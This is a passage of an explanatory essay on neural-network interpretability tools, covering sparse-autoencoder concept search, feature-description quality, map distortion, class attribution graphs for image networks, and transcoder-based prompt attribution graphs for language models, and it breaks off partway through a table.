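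In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest that mapping every feature may not be worthwhile, because many features are polysemantic or of poor quality and clutter the view. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, starts from a list of concepts grouped into categories. It shows only features whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.5 to at least one concept, a threshold the analyst can change. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. Another, compiled by a language model, has 1,683 concepts from eight academic subjects. They apply the lists to Gemma-2-2B with larger SAEs, which have about 65,000 features per layer.

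This tool uses the descriptions to choose which features to show and the features' own directions to place them, so an analyst can check whether the network's arrangement resembles a human one. Yan and colleagues found that features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more clearly separated in deep ones.

Next to the UMAP map, the tool draws a second picture using a method called ball mapper. It covers the features with balls of a fixed radius, draws each ball as a dot, and links two dots if their balls share a feature. Suppose the features for sugar, honey, bee and wasp lie in a row, each 0.2 from the next, and the radius is 0.25. A ball centred on honey contains sugar, honey and bee, and a ball centred on wasp contains bee and wasp. Both contain bee, so the tool links their dots. In the real data, Yan and colleagues found one dot containing sugar, honey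 and bee, on the border between food and animals. The links show which balls share features, so they stay correct however the dots are arranged on the screen. They do depend on the radius, since a large enough ball would put every feature in one dot.

### Features with the wrong description

All three tools rely on automated descriptions, and many of these are poor. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested Neuronpedia's descriptions of 1,000 random features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote new passages from each description, and they checked whether these activated the feature more strongly than random text did. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the new passages win, the clarity score is

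$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$$

The score is 0 when the description is no help and 1 when the new passages always win. It averaged 0.43 for the SAE with 16,384 features, the size that ConceptViz uses, which corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. For the SAE with about 65,000 features, the size that SAE Semantic Explorer uses, it averaged 0.29, or about 65%. One feature responded to having something "under one's belt", meaning an achievement, but its description was "belt", so an analyst looking for achievements would miss it and one looking for clothing would find it by mistake.

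In a more extreme case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, but its Neuronpedia description was about third-person singular verbs.

Li and colleagues reply that nobody has to trust the descriptions, because ConceptViz encourages users to check every feature against passages, their own text and steering. They add that better SAEs and better descriptions can replace the current ones as they appear. The first reply answers only half of the objection, because checking can expose a false match, as it did with the factory, but the analyst can't check a feature that the search never returned. The second has some support, since Puri and colleagues used a better prompt for writing descriptions and raised clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 for the smaller SAE and from 0.29 to 0.46 for the larger one. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily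 on the quality of the descriptions. Their search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Someone would have to read the passages to find out whether those descriptions leave out the animal or whether the model connects the broadcaster with the animal through their shared name.

Bad descriptions can also create regions on the map that correspond to nothing in the network. When Marcílio-Jr and Eler asked GPT-5 mini to describe each feature, they put double angle brackets around the words that activated it. Their published list has 21 features under "Markers", and the descriptions of at least 16 are about text in double angle brackets. One feature is described as responding to any bracketed word, whatever its meaning. GPT-5 mini probably often described the highlighting instead of the feature, although real web pages do contain such brackets. The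 map would then have grouped these features because their descriptions shared the same mistake. Running the features on text without brackets would show whether this explanation is correct.

Even an accurate description can mislead an analyst who reads it too early. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched three experts judge descriptions of features from the larger Gemma-2-9B. One expert read a summary of the descriptions before the passages. For one feature the summary was "missing", and the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description, then reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". The same thing happened with two more features, but not to the experts who read the passages first. In a concept search, it is hard to avoid reading the description first, because analysts find the feature through it. Hiding the description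 until the analyst has read some passages would be an easy improvement.

An analyst with labelled examples of a concept can also search without descriptions, by looking for the feature whose activation best separates those examples from other texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) selected features this way before asking GPT-4o to describe them. Some of the descriptions were wrong, so a search by description could have missed features that detect the concept well. However, this method requires somebody to collect the examples.

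### Distances on a flat map

The maps have their own problem, because two dimensions are too few. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask when a map can keep neighbours close and everything else apart. In the simplest version of their definition, neighbours must always be less than some fixed distance *r* apart, and all other pairs at least *r* apart.

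This fails on a flat map even in a small example. Suppose a feature for "plant" has six neighbours that are unrelated to each other, such as features for gardening, car factories and undercover agents. All six have to lie within *r* of "plant". At least two of them must then be in directions 60 degrees or less apart, which puts them within *r* of each other. So the map shows at least two unrelated features as neighbours.

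Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. This rules out faithful flat maps of most very large collections. The result is less informative about a map of 16,384 features, because their general formula guarantees a minimum of only about two dimensions at that size and because real features form more regular patterns than random ones. The distortion in a particular map therefore has to be measured. Yan and colleagues give one measured case, in which two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space but UMAP misrepresents how close they are.

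UMAP also involves chance. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) warns that on some data the clusters and outliers change from one run to the next. On other data they stay the same but reflect only noise, so a stable cluster may not be real. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly treat the distances between clusters as real, though UMAP does not preserve them.

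Concept Explorer treats a point's distance from any dense group on the map as one sign of a rare concept, but UMAP can distort that distance. Its other signs are safer because they don't depend on the map. The size of a landmark's region comes from the random walks, and the similarity of two descriptions comes from their full embeddings. In ConceptViz's superhero case, the map did no harm because the expert took closeness as a reason to test feature 9638 and then tested it. The danger is greater for features that the map places far away, since analysts may never look at them.

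### Concepts nobody thought to look for

An analyst who searches only for expected concepts will miss the unexpected ones, even if the descriptions and map are perfect. Kim and colleagues consider tools like ConceptViz effective for targeted exploration but unsuited to finding unknown failures.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that SAEs are most useful when the analyst can't name the concept in advance. They cite an evaluation on 113 tasks with known concepts, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. So an analyst who only wants to detect a known concept, and has labelled examples, can probably do without an SAE. The better argument for concept search is that it can lead an analyst from one concept to another, as from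 superheroes to a separate feature for film franchises, which a classifier for a known concept would not have done.

Li and colleagues answer that a query is only one way to start using their tool. In their user study, some participants preferred to browse the map, and many reported finding things they had not been looking for. Concept Explorer makes browsing easier because its top level gives an overview before the analyst types anything. But browsing leads people to whatever has a noticeable description or a prominent place on the map, which may have no bearing on what the model does. Kerrigan and colleagues make the related complaint that, for a classifier, SAE browsers such as Neuronpedia don't direct users to the features that matter for the task or show how those features relate to the classifier's predictions.

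In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) combine attribution with concept search in an image classifier. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most and average their embeddings. The embedding model handles both images and text, so they can compare a typed concept with this average without a written description of the neuron. A search for "watermark" finds neurons that respond to text printed over photographs.

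They then use the same comparison in reverse. For the class "ox", they list the neurons that contribute most to the prediction, remove those that match an expected concept, such as horns, and inspect the rest by hand. In one layer, the remaining neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The analyst doesn't have to think of these concepts in advance, but may still have to inspect many neurons, because very abstract or polysemantic neurons also fail to match any expected concept. VGG-16, an older classifier, had many such neurons.

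## Summarising how an image network represents a class

A list of channels doesn't show how they work together. An analyst who finds that channels for horns, fur and grass contribute to the class "ox" still doesn't know which earlier channels feed the horns channel, or whether grass matters for most images of oxen or only a few. A class attribution graph is a diagram of the channels that matter most for one class and the strongest influences between them, combined over many images. Hohman and colleagues introduced these graphs with Summit in 2019. They made one for each of InceptionV1's 1,000 classes, using the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, the network's training set.

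### From photographs to a graph

Summit runs every photograph through the network and records each channel's largest activation anywhere in the photograph. Averaging the activations instead would dilute a strong response to something small, such as an eye.

Next, Summit selects the top channels in each layer for each photograph. The obvious rule is to take a fixed number, but this ignores how the activation is distributed. Hohman and colleagues preferred to take the strongest channels up to a fixed share of the layer's total. Here are both rules applied to two invented photographs and a layer of five channels:

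| Channel maxima | Total | Top two | Largest set holding at most 80% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 16 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 (75%) |
| 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 16 | 4, 4 | 4, 4, 3 (69%) |

One more channel would take either set to 87.5%. The share rule keeps an extra channel for the second photograph because that photograph's activation is more evenly spread.

Summit's share is only 3% because real layers have hundreds of channels. With 500 equally active channels, 3% would be 15 channels. The published rule is ambiguous because the formula selects channels as long as their total is at most 3%, while the written explanation says to add channels until the total exceeds 3%. If the strongest channel alone held 4%, the formula would select nothing, while the written rule would select that channel. The written rule makes more sense, because a dominant channel is the one an analyst would most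 want to keep.

Summit then counts how many photographs of the class selected each channel. These counts show what is active, but not how the channels are connected. For that, Summit uses the fact that a convolutional layer computes each channel as a sum with a separate term for every channel in the layer before:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_{ij}$$

Here *X<sub>i</sub>* is the activation map of earlier channel *i*, *K<sub>ij</sub>* is a small grid of learned weights, and the star means sliding the grid across the map. Each term is a map of what channel *i* contributes to channel *j* at every position. Summit uses the largest value in this map as the influence of channel *i* on channel *j*. Suppose an eye channel contributes 5 at one position, and a fur channel contributes 2 at each of ten positions. The eye channel has more influence (5 against 2), though the fur channel would have more if Summit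 summed the values instead (20 against 5). Hohman and colleagues chose the largest value because they wanted to know how strongly a feature appears, not in how many places.

For each later channel, Summit records the five most influential earlier channels in each photograph and counts these links over the class. A fixed number works better here because influence was less often concentrated in a few channels. The method tends to miss channels that strongly suppress others, because their contributions are negative and rarely reach the top five. It can also count a link whose largest contribution occurs where other terms cancel it and the later channel isn't active.

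The result is a network of a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links, far too large to read. Summit reduces it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm behind Google's early ranking of web pages. Imagine a walker who moves from channel to channel, usually along a link but sometimes by jumping to a channel that is often active for the class. A channel's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

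$$r_j = (1-d)\,s_j + d\sum_i r_i \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{ik}}$$

In this formula, *s<sub>j</sub>* is the channel's scaled activation count, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of photographs with a recorded link from *i* to *j*, and *d* is the chance of following a link. A channel with strong links to other important channels can therefore outrank one with the same activation count. Summit runs 100 iterations of this calculation, then keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer, up to 7.5% of the layer's PageRank weight.

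Generating everything for all 1,000 classes took less than 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors. The finished graph has one row per layer, with the last layer at the top. Each channel appears as a feature visualisation, sized by its activation count, and thicker lines mean stronger influence. Pointing at a channel brings up ten image patches that activate it strongly, which helps when the synthetic image is hard to read. In one late layer, the graph for "strawberry" has a few large channels, while the graph for "drum" has many small ones, which suggests that the network combines more features to represent a drum.

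### The fish and the hands

The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Hohman and colleagues found many channels for fingers, hands and people in the early layers of its graph, but none for fish or water. Channels for fish and scales first appeared in a middle layer, and these responded to the fish's body rather than its eyes, face or fins. One channel responded to hands holding fish. They checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding up the fish.

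They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because its spines are venomous. Its graph had no channels for people. It had channels for stripes and quills, which fed a channel for orange fish in the last layers.

The graph shows that channels for people are among the most active for many tench photographs, and that they feed the "hands holding fish" channel. The analyst chose that channel's name based on the image patches. Hohman and colleagues also infer that the tench prediction depends on this channel, but the graph can't show that. The algorithm never uses the network's score for "tench", so the graph would look the same even if the final classification step ignored the channel.

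The lionfish comparison rules out the possibility that people channels are active for every fish. It doesn't show whether the network depends on these channels to recognise tench, because the lionfish photographs also contain fewer people. One could test this by setting the hands channel to zero and seeing whether the tench score falls, or by giving the network photographs of tench with nobody in them. Hohman and colleagues report neither test. Their conclusion is still plausible, since hands are a useful clue in these photographs and training reinforces the use of such clues.

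The same caution applies to comparisons between classes. The graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear" share many channels in the middle layers and then separate into channels for black and brown fur and faces. This pattern would appear if the network told the bears apart by colour, but also if the colour channels were active while the network relied on something else.

### Grouping channels that detect the same thing

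Many channels in a class graph are near-duplicates. InceptionV1, for instance, has several for dog faces, and an analyst reading them one by one may not notice that they belong together. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021), a successor to Summit, groups such channels automatically.

The first stage compares the photographs that activate the channels. For each channel, NeuroCartography finds the 200 photographs that activate it most. The similarity *s* of two channels is the number of photographs they share divided by the number of different photographs in the two sets. If they share 40, *s* is 40/360, or about 0.11. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the tool uses hashing, which sorts channels into buckets so that similar ones are likely to land together. With the settings Park and colleagues chose, the chance that two channels meet in at least one bucket is

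$$1 - (1 - s^3)^{2000}$$

This is about 94% for channels that share 40 photographs and under 2% for channels that share eight.

Such a lenient rule would group cars with roads, because they often appear in the same photographs. The second stage therefore compares where the channels are active. It measures their overlap in up to 100 of the group's photographs by dividing the area where both channels are active by the area where either is. A car channel and a road channel respond to different parts of the picture, so this usually separates them. At this stage, the chance of a match is about 99% for an overlap of 90%, but only 9% for an overlap of 70%. However, a match in a single photograph is enough to group two channels, so one coincidence can join channels that usually respond to different things.

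NeuroCartography then draws the same kind of graph as Summit, but with groups of channels in place of single channels. It picks the five most active channels per layer in each photograph, returning to the fixed-number rule that Summit avoided, and counts how often each channel is picked. A group's importance is the average count of its most important members, up to ten. The strength of the link between two groups is the average influence between their members.

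To test the groups, Park and colleagues recruited 244 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed image patches for six channels, usually five from one group and one random intruder, and asked which belonged together. People wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups picked by hand. When all six channels were random, people wrongly selected 30.6% of the channels. The automatic groups therefore look fairly coherent, though the result for random channels shows how readily people see patterns where there are none. The experiment can't show whether the network uses the channels in a group in the same way.

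Another function, the concept cascade, comes closer to testing what a group does. When the analyst clicks on a group, the tool sets its channels to 1 at every position and passes the result forward through the network, without using a photograph. Doing this with the "dog face" group activated later channels for furry dog faces and bear faces. This intervenes directly on the network, but the activations are artificial because no photograph has a dog's face at every position.

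NeuroCartography can't split a polysemantic channel, so the one for cat faces and car fronts has to go into a group whole, although half of its behaviour belongs elsewhere. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) avoids this by building its class graphs from concepts it discovers in each layer instead of from single channels. According to *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025), the drawback is that these concepts don't correspond to the network's own parts, which makes it hard to locate a concept exactly.

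### Comparing two models

Channels also make it hard to compare two networks, because channel 40 in one has no counterpart in the other. *CAN* (Concept-Aligned Neurons; Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compares networks through words instead. Its "neurons" are whole channels in an image network like InceptionV1.

The user picks one layer from each network and a set of photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rates how well each concept word fits each photograph. A channel gets a high score for a concept if it is most active on the photographs that CLIP rates highly for that concept. CAN counts the channel as detecting the concept if the score is above 0.16, a cut-off taken from an earlier user study. It arranges the concepts in a hierarchy based on WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the user can compare the networks on "animal" and then on particular breeds of dog.

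CAN reports two kinds of coverage. If 60 of a layer's 2,000 channels detect "dog", the neuron coverage of "dog" is 3%. If one channel detects 5 of the 250 concepts at some level of the hierarchy, its concept coverage is 2%. High neuron coverage may mean that the channels are redundant, or that each detects something more specific, such as one breed. High concept coverage suggests a polysemantic channel.

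In one case study, Li and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The first learned 550 classes of artificial objects and the second learned 450 classes of natural ones. Both had channels for underwater scenes, but those in the first network responded to snorkels and oxygen masks, and those in the second to anemone fish and sea slugs. This is reassuring, since it matches the known difference in training. Li and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The transformer had fewer units per concept overall, but a similar share of its units represented living things.

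That second result is less certain. With a fixed cut-off, a network with generally lower scores will appear to detect fewer concepts, whatever it has learned. CAN has a slider for the cut-off, and a difference between two networks is more convincing if it remains when the user moves the slider. The choice of layers can also change the result. The words are only as reliable as CLIP's associations. Li and colleagues found dog channels labelled "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey", and suspect that CLIP had learned the names from captions on pictures of pet dogs.

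### What pooling hides

Counting how many images in a class activate each channel can hide subgroups, because the counts don't record which channels were active together. Suppose half the photographs of one class activate "hands" and "scales", and the other half activate "water" and "fins". In another class of the same size, half activate "hands" and "fins", and the other half "water" and "scales". Every channel has the same count in both classes, although the channels are active in different combinations.

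In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) list how relevant every channel was to the prediction for each photograph. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to the lists for a class, which models them as several overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way in which the network recognises the class. The analyst has to choose the number of clouds. The prototypes can expose problems that a single graph would obscure. In ImageNet, the researchers found prototypes for tigers in the class "tiger cat" and for buses in "passenger car", which revealed labelling mistakes. The method can also flag a new photograph that is far from every prototype and list what is unusual about it. For one flamingo, the network relied less on red and more on water than it typically does.

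*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) distinguishes a concept's prevalence, or how often it is the most important concept in a class's images, from its reliability, or how likely it is to lead to a correct prediction. Hands might be prevalent for tench but unreliable if people in other photographs hold up other fish, and Summit's counts can't separate prevalence from reliability.

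If a channel determines the network's answer for 20 photographs out of 1,000 and is barely active for the rest, its count is about 20, and it will probably miss the cut-off for the graph. Summit's slider only filters channels that are already in the graph, so the analyst needs graphs of single images to find such a channel.

Kwon and colleagues build several small graphs for each image. They start from channels whose activation is in the top 1% across all images, set each one to zero, and find the channels in the next layer whose activation falls sharply. They keep a link only if the two channels also share enough of their top images, then repeat the process from the new channels. The method produced 17 graphs for a photograph of a scoreboard, including ones for the sky, the flags and the clock. ResNet-50 misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball, and removing a graph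 of soccer-ball concepts raised the score for the correct answer.

They also ran the kind of test that the tench graph lacks. Across 100 images, removing the channels in the graphs cut ResNet-50's average output score from 17.17 to 6.41, while removing the same number of random channels cut it only to 15.66, so the channels in the graphs clearly matter. The comparison favours the graphs a little, though, because the method starts from unusually active channels, while many random ones would have had little activity to remove. Removing equally active channels from outside the graphs would be a harder test.

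Vision transformers make single-image graphs more difficult because they mix information from distant parts of the picture, so a feature may not be active in the place that caused it. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, therefore trace each feature back to the pixels responsible. They find concepts across the whole dataset, then use integrated gradients to measure how one concept influences another in a particular image. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoder features instead. The outputs of these features add up as they pass through the network, so one feature's influence on a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed measure of how well their directions match. This holds while the later feature stays among the 1,024 that the transcoder keeps active.

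Nobody can read a separate graph for each of a million photographs, so graphs of single images bring back the problem Summit was meant to solve. It seems best to start with the class graph, then divide the class into prototypes, and use single-image graphs only for outliers and mistakes.

Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active whatever the image showed, including one that responded to the frame of the picture. These channels had appeared in many class graphs as if they were important features, so the team excluded them and recomputed all the graphs. This removes only channels that are active for everything, so the graphs may still include others that the network doesn't use.

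Hohman and colleagues suggest replacing activations with relevance scores, a type of attribution score. Dreyer and colleagues did this for their prototypes. In VGG-16, relevance scores separated eight classes of cats and their relatives more cleanly than activations did. This would be expected if relevance scores filter out channels that are active but irrelevant.

A newer interactive tool, BAGEL, compares what a network encodes with what is in its training data. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, train a simple classifier on each layer to detect each concept, such as snow. The tool then draws a line between a class and a concept. The line is green if the concept is common in both the class's photographs and the classifier's detections, blue if only in the photographs, and red if only in the detections.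 For tench, the line to "person" would probably be green, and the analyst could conclude that the association comes from the data and that the layer carries information about people. But a classifier can detect people from a layer's activations even if the network never uses that information, so the analyst would still need to test whether it affects the tench score, as with a large channel in Summit.

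## Tracing how a language model reached one answer

A class graph combines many photographs, but people who use language models often want to know how the model reached a single answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together and skip the state. The output is the same either way, so the analyst has to look at the steps in between to tell which happened.

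A prompt attribution graph is a diagram of the features or neurons that led a language model to one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one from transcoder features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the same team at Anthropic, uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Replacing part of the model

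Each layer of a language model has attention as well as an MLP. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention and replace the MLPs with a transcoder.

They use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can add to the output of every later MLP as well as the one in its own layer. If *x*<sup>ℓ</sup> is a token's list of numbers at layer ℓ, the feature activations *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> and the imitation of the MLP's output *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> are

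$$a^{\ell} = f(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}) \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

where *f* sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. An ordinary per-layer transcoder has only the term *k* = ℓ in the sum.

The extra connections make the graphs shorter. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder used only Copenhagen features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the longer graph, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.

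Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, for Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders performed worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically.

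Even a good transcoder changes many of a model's answers when it fully replaces the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model answered correctly but not very confidently. The best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of these prompts. A replacement that outputs "Houston" can't be used to explain why the original model output "Austin", so the researchers correct the replacement separately for each prompt.

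The researchers hold the attention patterns and the factors the model uses to rescale its numbers between steps fixed at their values from the real run. They then measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed list of numbers, which appears in the graph as an error node. Adding the errors back forces the corrected version to give the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two reach the answer in the same way.

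### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. A feature gets a separate node for each token on which it is active. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the source. The factor *w<sub>s→t</sub>* measures how well what the source writes matches what the target reads, including what attention carries from one token to another. The edges into a feature add up to its input, the number that *f* compares with the threshold.

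Suppose a Texas feature has a threshold of 2 (the numbers are invented). A Dallas feature with an activation of 5 and a *w* of 0.6 contributes 3 to the Texas feature's input. An error node contributes 1, and another feature contributes −0.5. The total input is 3.5, which is above the threshold, so the Texas feature has an activation of 3.5.

These contributions are exact for the corrected replacement when attention and rescaling are fixed, whereas attribution in an ordinary network is an approximation. But an edge weight can differ from the effect of removing the source. Without the Dallas feature, the input would be 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero. That is a drop of 3.5, while the edge weight is 3.

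Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. An analyst who traces an answer back to an error node has to stop there.

### Total influence and pruning

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Choosing which nodes to keep requires a score that counts both a node's direct effect on the output and its effects through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each edge becomes a share of that node's input.

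In an invented example, the output "Austin" gets 0.8 of its input from a "say Austin" feature, which promotes that word, and 0.2 from a "Texas" feature. The "say Austin" feature gets 0.75 of its input from the "Texas" feature and 0.25 from a "capital" feature.

| Node | Direct share of "Austin" | Share through "say Austin" | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" | 0.8 | none | 0.8 |
| "Texas" | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 | 0.8 |
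| "capital" | 0 | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The total influence of "Texas" is 0.8, four times its direct share. "Say Austin" has the same total influence, but a ranking by direct share would put "Texas" well below it and give "capital" a score of zero.

For a large graph, the program puts all the shares into a table *A*. The table multiplied by itself, *A*², gives the influence along paths of two steps, *A*³ gives paths of three, and so on. The sum has a short form:

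$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If there are several possible next tokens, the program averages the influence on them, weighting each token by its probability.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this score on 20 prompts by removing every feature in turn. Total influence predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edge weights did, and activation predicted it least well. But the score has no sign, so a feature that strongly suppresses "Austin" can rank as high as one that promotes it. The analyst needs to check the original edge before saying that a feature helped.

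Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen part of the total influence, 80% by default. In the invented example, a limit of 90% would keep "say Austin" and "Texas", which have 1.6 of the total 1.8, and drop "capital". The diagram would then make it look as if the model goes from Texas to Austin whatever the question. The program next scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keeps those that account for 98% of the total.

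A stricter limit gives a smaller graph that explains less. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph, rather than from error nodes or nodes that pruning has removed. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt in which the model completes an acronym:

| Limit | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
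| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that the analyst can trace back to the prompt. Suppose that, in the invented example, "Texas" draws 0.7 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.3 from an error node, while "capital" draws all of its input from the prompt. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. On one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a per-layer one, although completeness was almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). A single error node anywhere on a long path prevents the analyst from tracing that path to the prompt, which is a good reason to prefer short paths.

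### Following the Dallas graph on the screen

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source program that builds these graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The program uses the same interface as the original papers. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can enter a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds without writing code. Hanna and colleagues used the program to repeat the Dallas study on Gemma-2-2B.

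The main pane shows the graph, with the tokens of the prompt from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. The analyst clicks on the output "Austin", and a second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it. Clicking on a node opens its dashboard in a third pane, with example texts and the words it promotes. The analyst labels the feature, then moves on to its inputs, working back towards the prompt.

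Features near the prompt and near the output are easiest to label. An early feature may respond only to the word "Dallas", and a late one may simply make "Austin" a more likely output. Features in the middle are more abstract, so the analyst also has to look at their connections. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated descriptions but found human labels more reliable.

Human labels can be wrong too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they tested each feature on every pair of numbers up to 99 and found that they had misread several features by looking only at examples. One feature responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, but they had labelled it as a feature for sums ending in 5 because such sums followed it in the text. Mistakes like this are harder to notice in most other subjects, which have no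 complete list of cases to check.

In the Dallas graph for Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that activates just before "Austin" but makes the word less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. An analyst who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would probably mislabel it "say Austin".

When a node looks important, the analyst pins it, which copies it to a fourth pane that holds the simplified graph. The analyst then groups pinned nodes into supernodes, named groups of nodes that seem to play the same role. In the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They combined the three into one supernode because the model only needed the letter D, so the differences didn't matter. They generally want the nodes in a group to promote each other and to push later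 nodes in the same direction. This rule would keep the feature that suppresses "Austin" out of the "say Austin" group.

The program then draws arrows between the groups. To find an arrow's strength, it takes each node in the receiving group, adds up the shares of its input that come from the source group, and averages these sums. Nodes that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more in this average.

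In the finished diagram for Haiku, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". Both routes lead to "say Austin", which promotes the answer. "Texas", "say a capital" and the "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. When they tested the diagram by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

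Tracing back can also lead to a step the analyst didn't expect. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line in "rabbit". The graph led back from this word to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had assumed that the model chose the word only when it got there. They found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

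### Two ways to group the same nodes

In their published, labelled Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues pinned 26 nodes and put 19 of them into five supernodes. The largest, "Texas", has six features, all active on the word "Dallas". One of them, feature 15589 in layer 20, is also active on the last word of the prompt, "is". They pinned the feature's node at "is" too, but left it out of the group.

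It would be just as reasonable to include it. The feature is the same in both places, and "Texas" describes it equally well.

| | Published grouping | Alternative grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in "Texas" | Six, all on "Dallas" | The same six, plus feature 15589 on "is" |
| What the diagram shows | A "Texas" group and a separate node on the last word | A single "Texas" group |
| What a reader would believe | The model identifies the state at the city's name, and information about Texas is also present where it answers | The model has one Texas step between the question and the answer |
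| What "switching off Texas" means | Suppressing the features on "Dallas" only | Suppressing them on both words |

The alternative is simpler and makes the two-step explanation easier to see. The published version shows more about where things happen, and it matches Hanna and colleagues' test, which suppressed the Texas features only on "Dallas".

Grouping can also change the answer to the main question, whether the model goes through the state or takes a shortcut. Suppose "Austin" draws its input from four features (again with invented numbers):

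| Feature | Share of "Austin" |
|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | 0.1 |
| Large cities in Texas | 0.4 |
| The government of Texas | 0.3 |
| Capitals | 0.2 |

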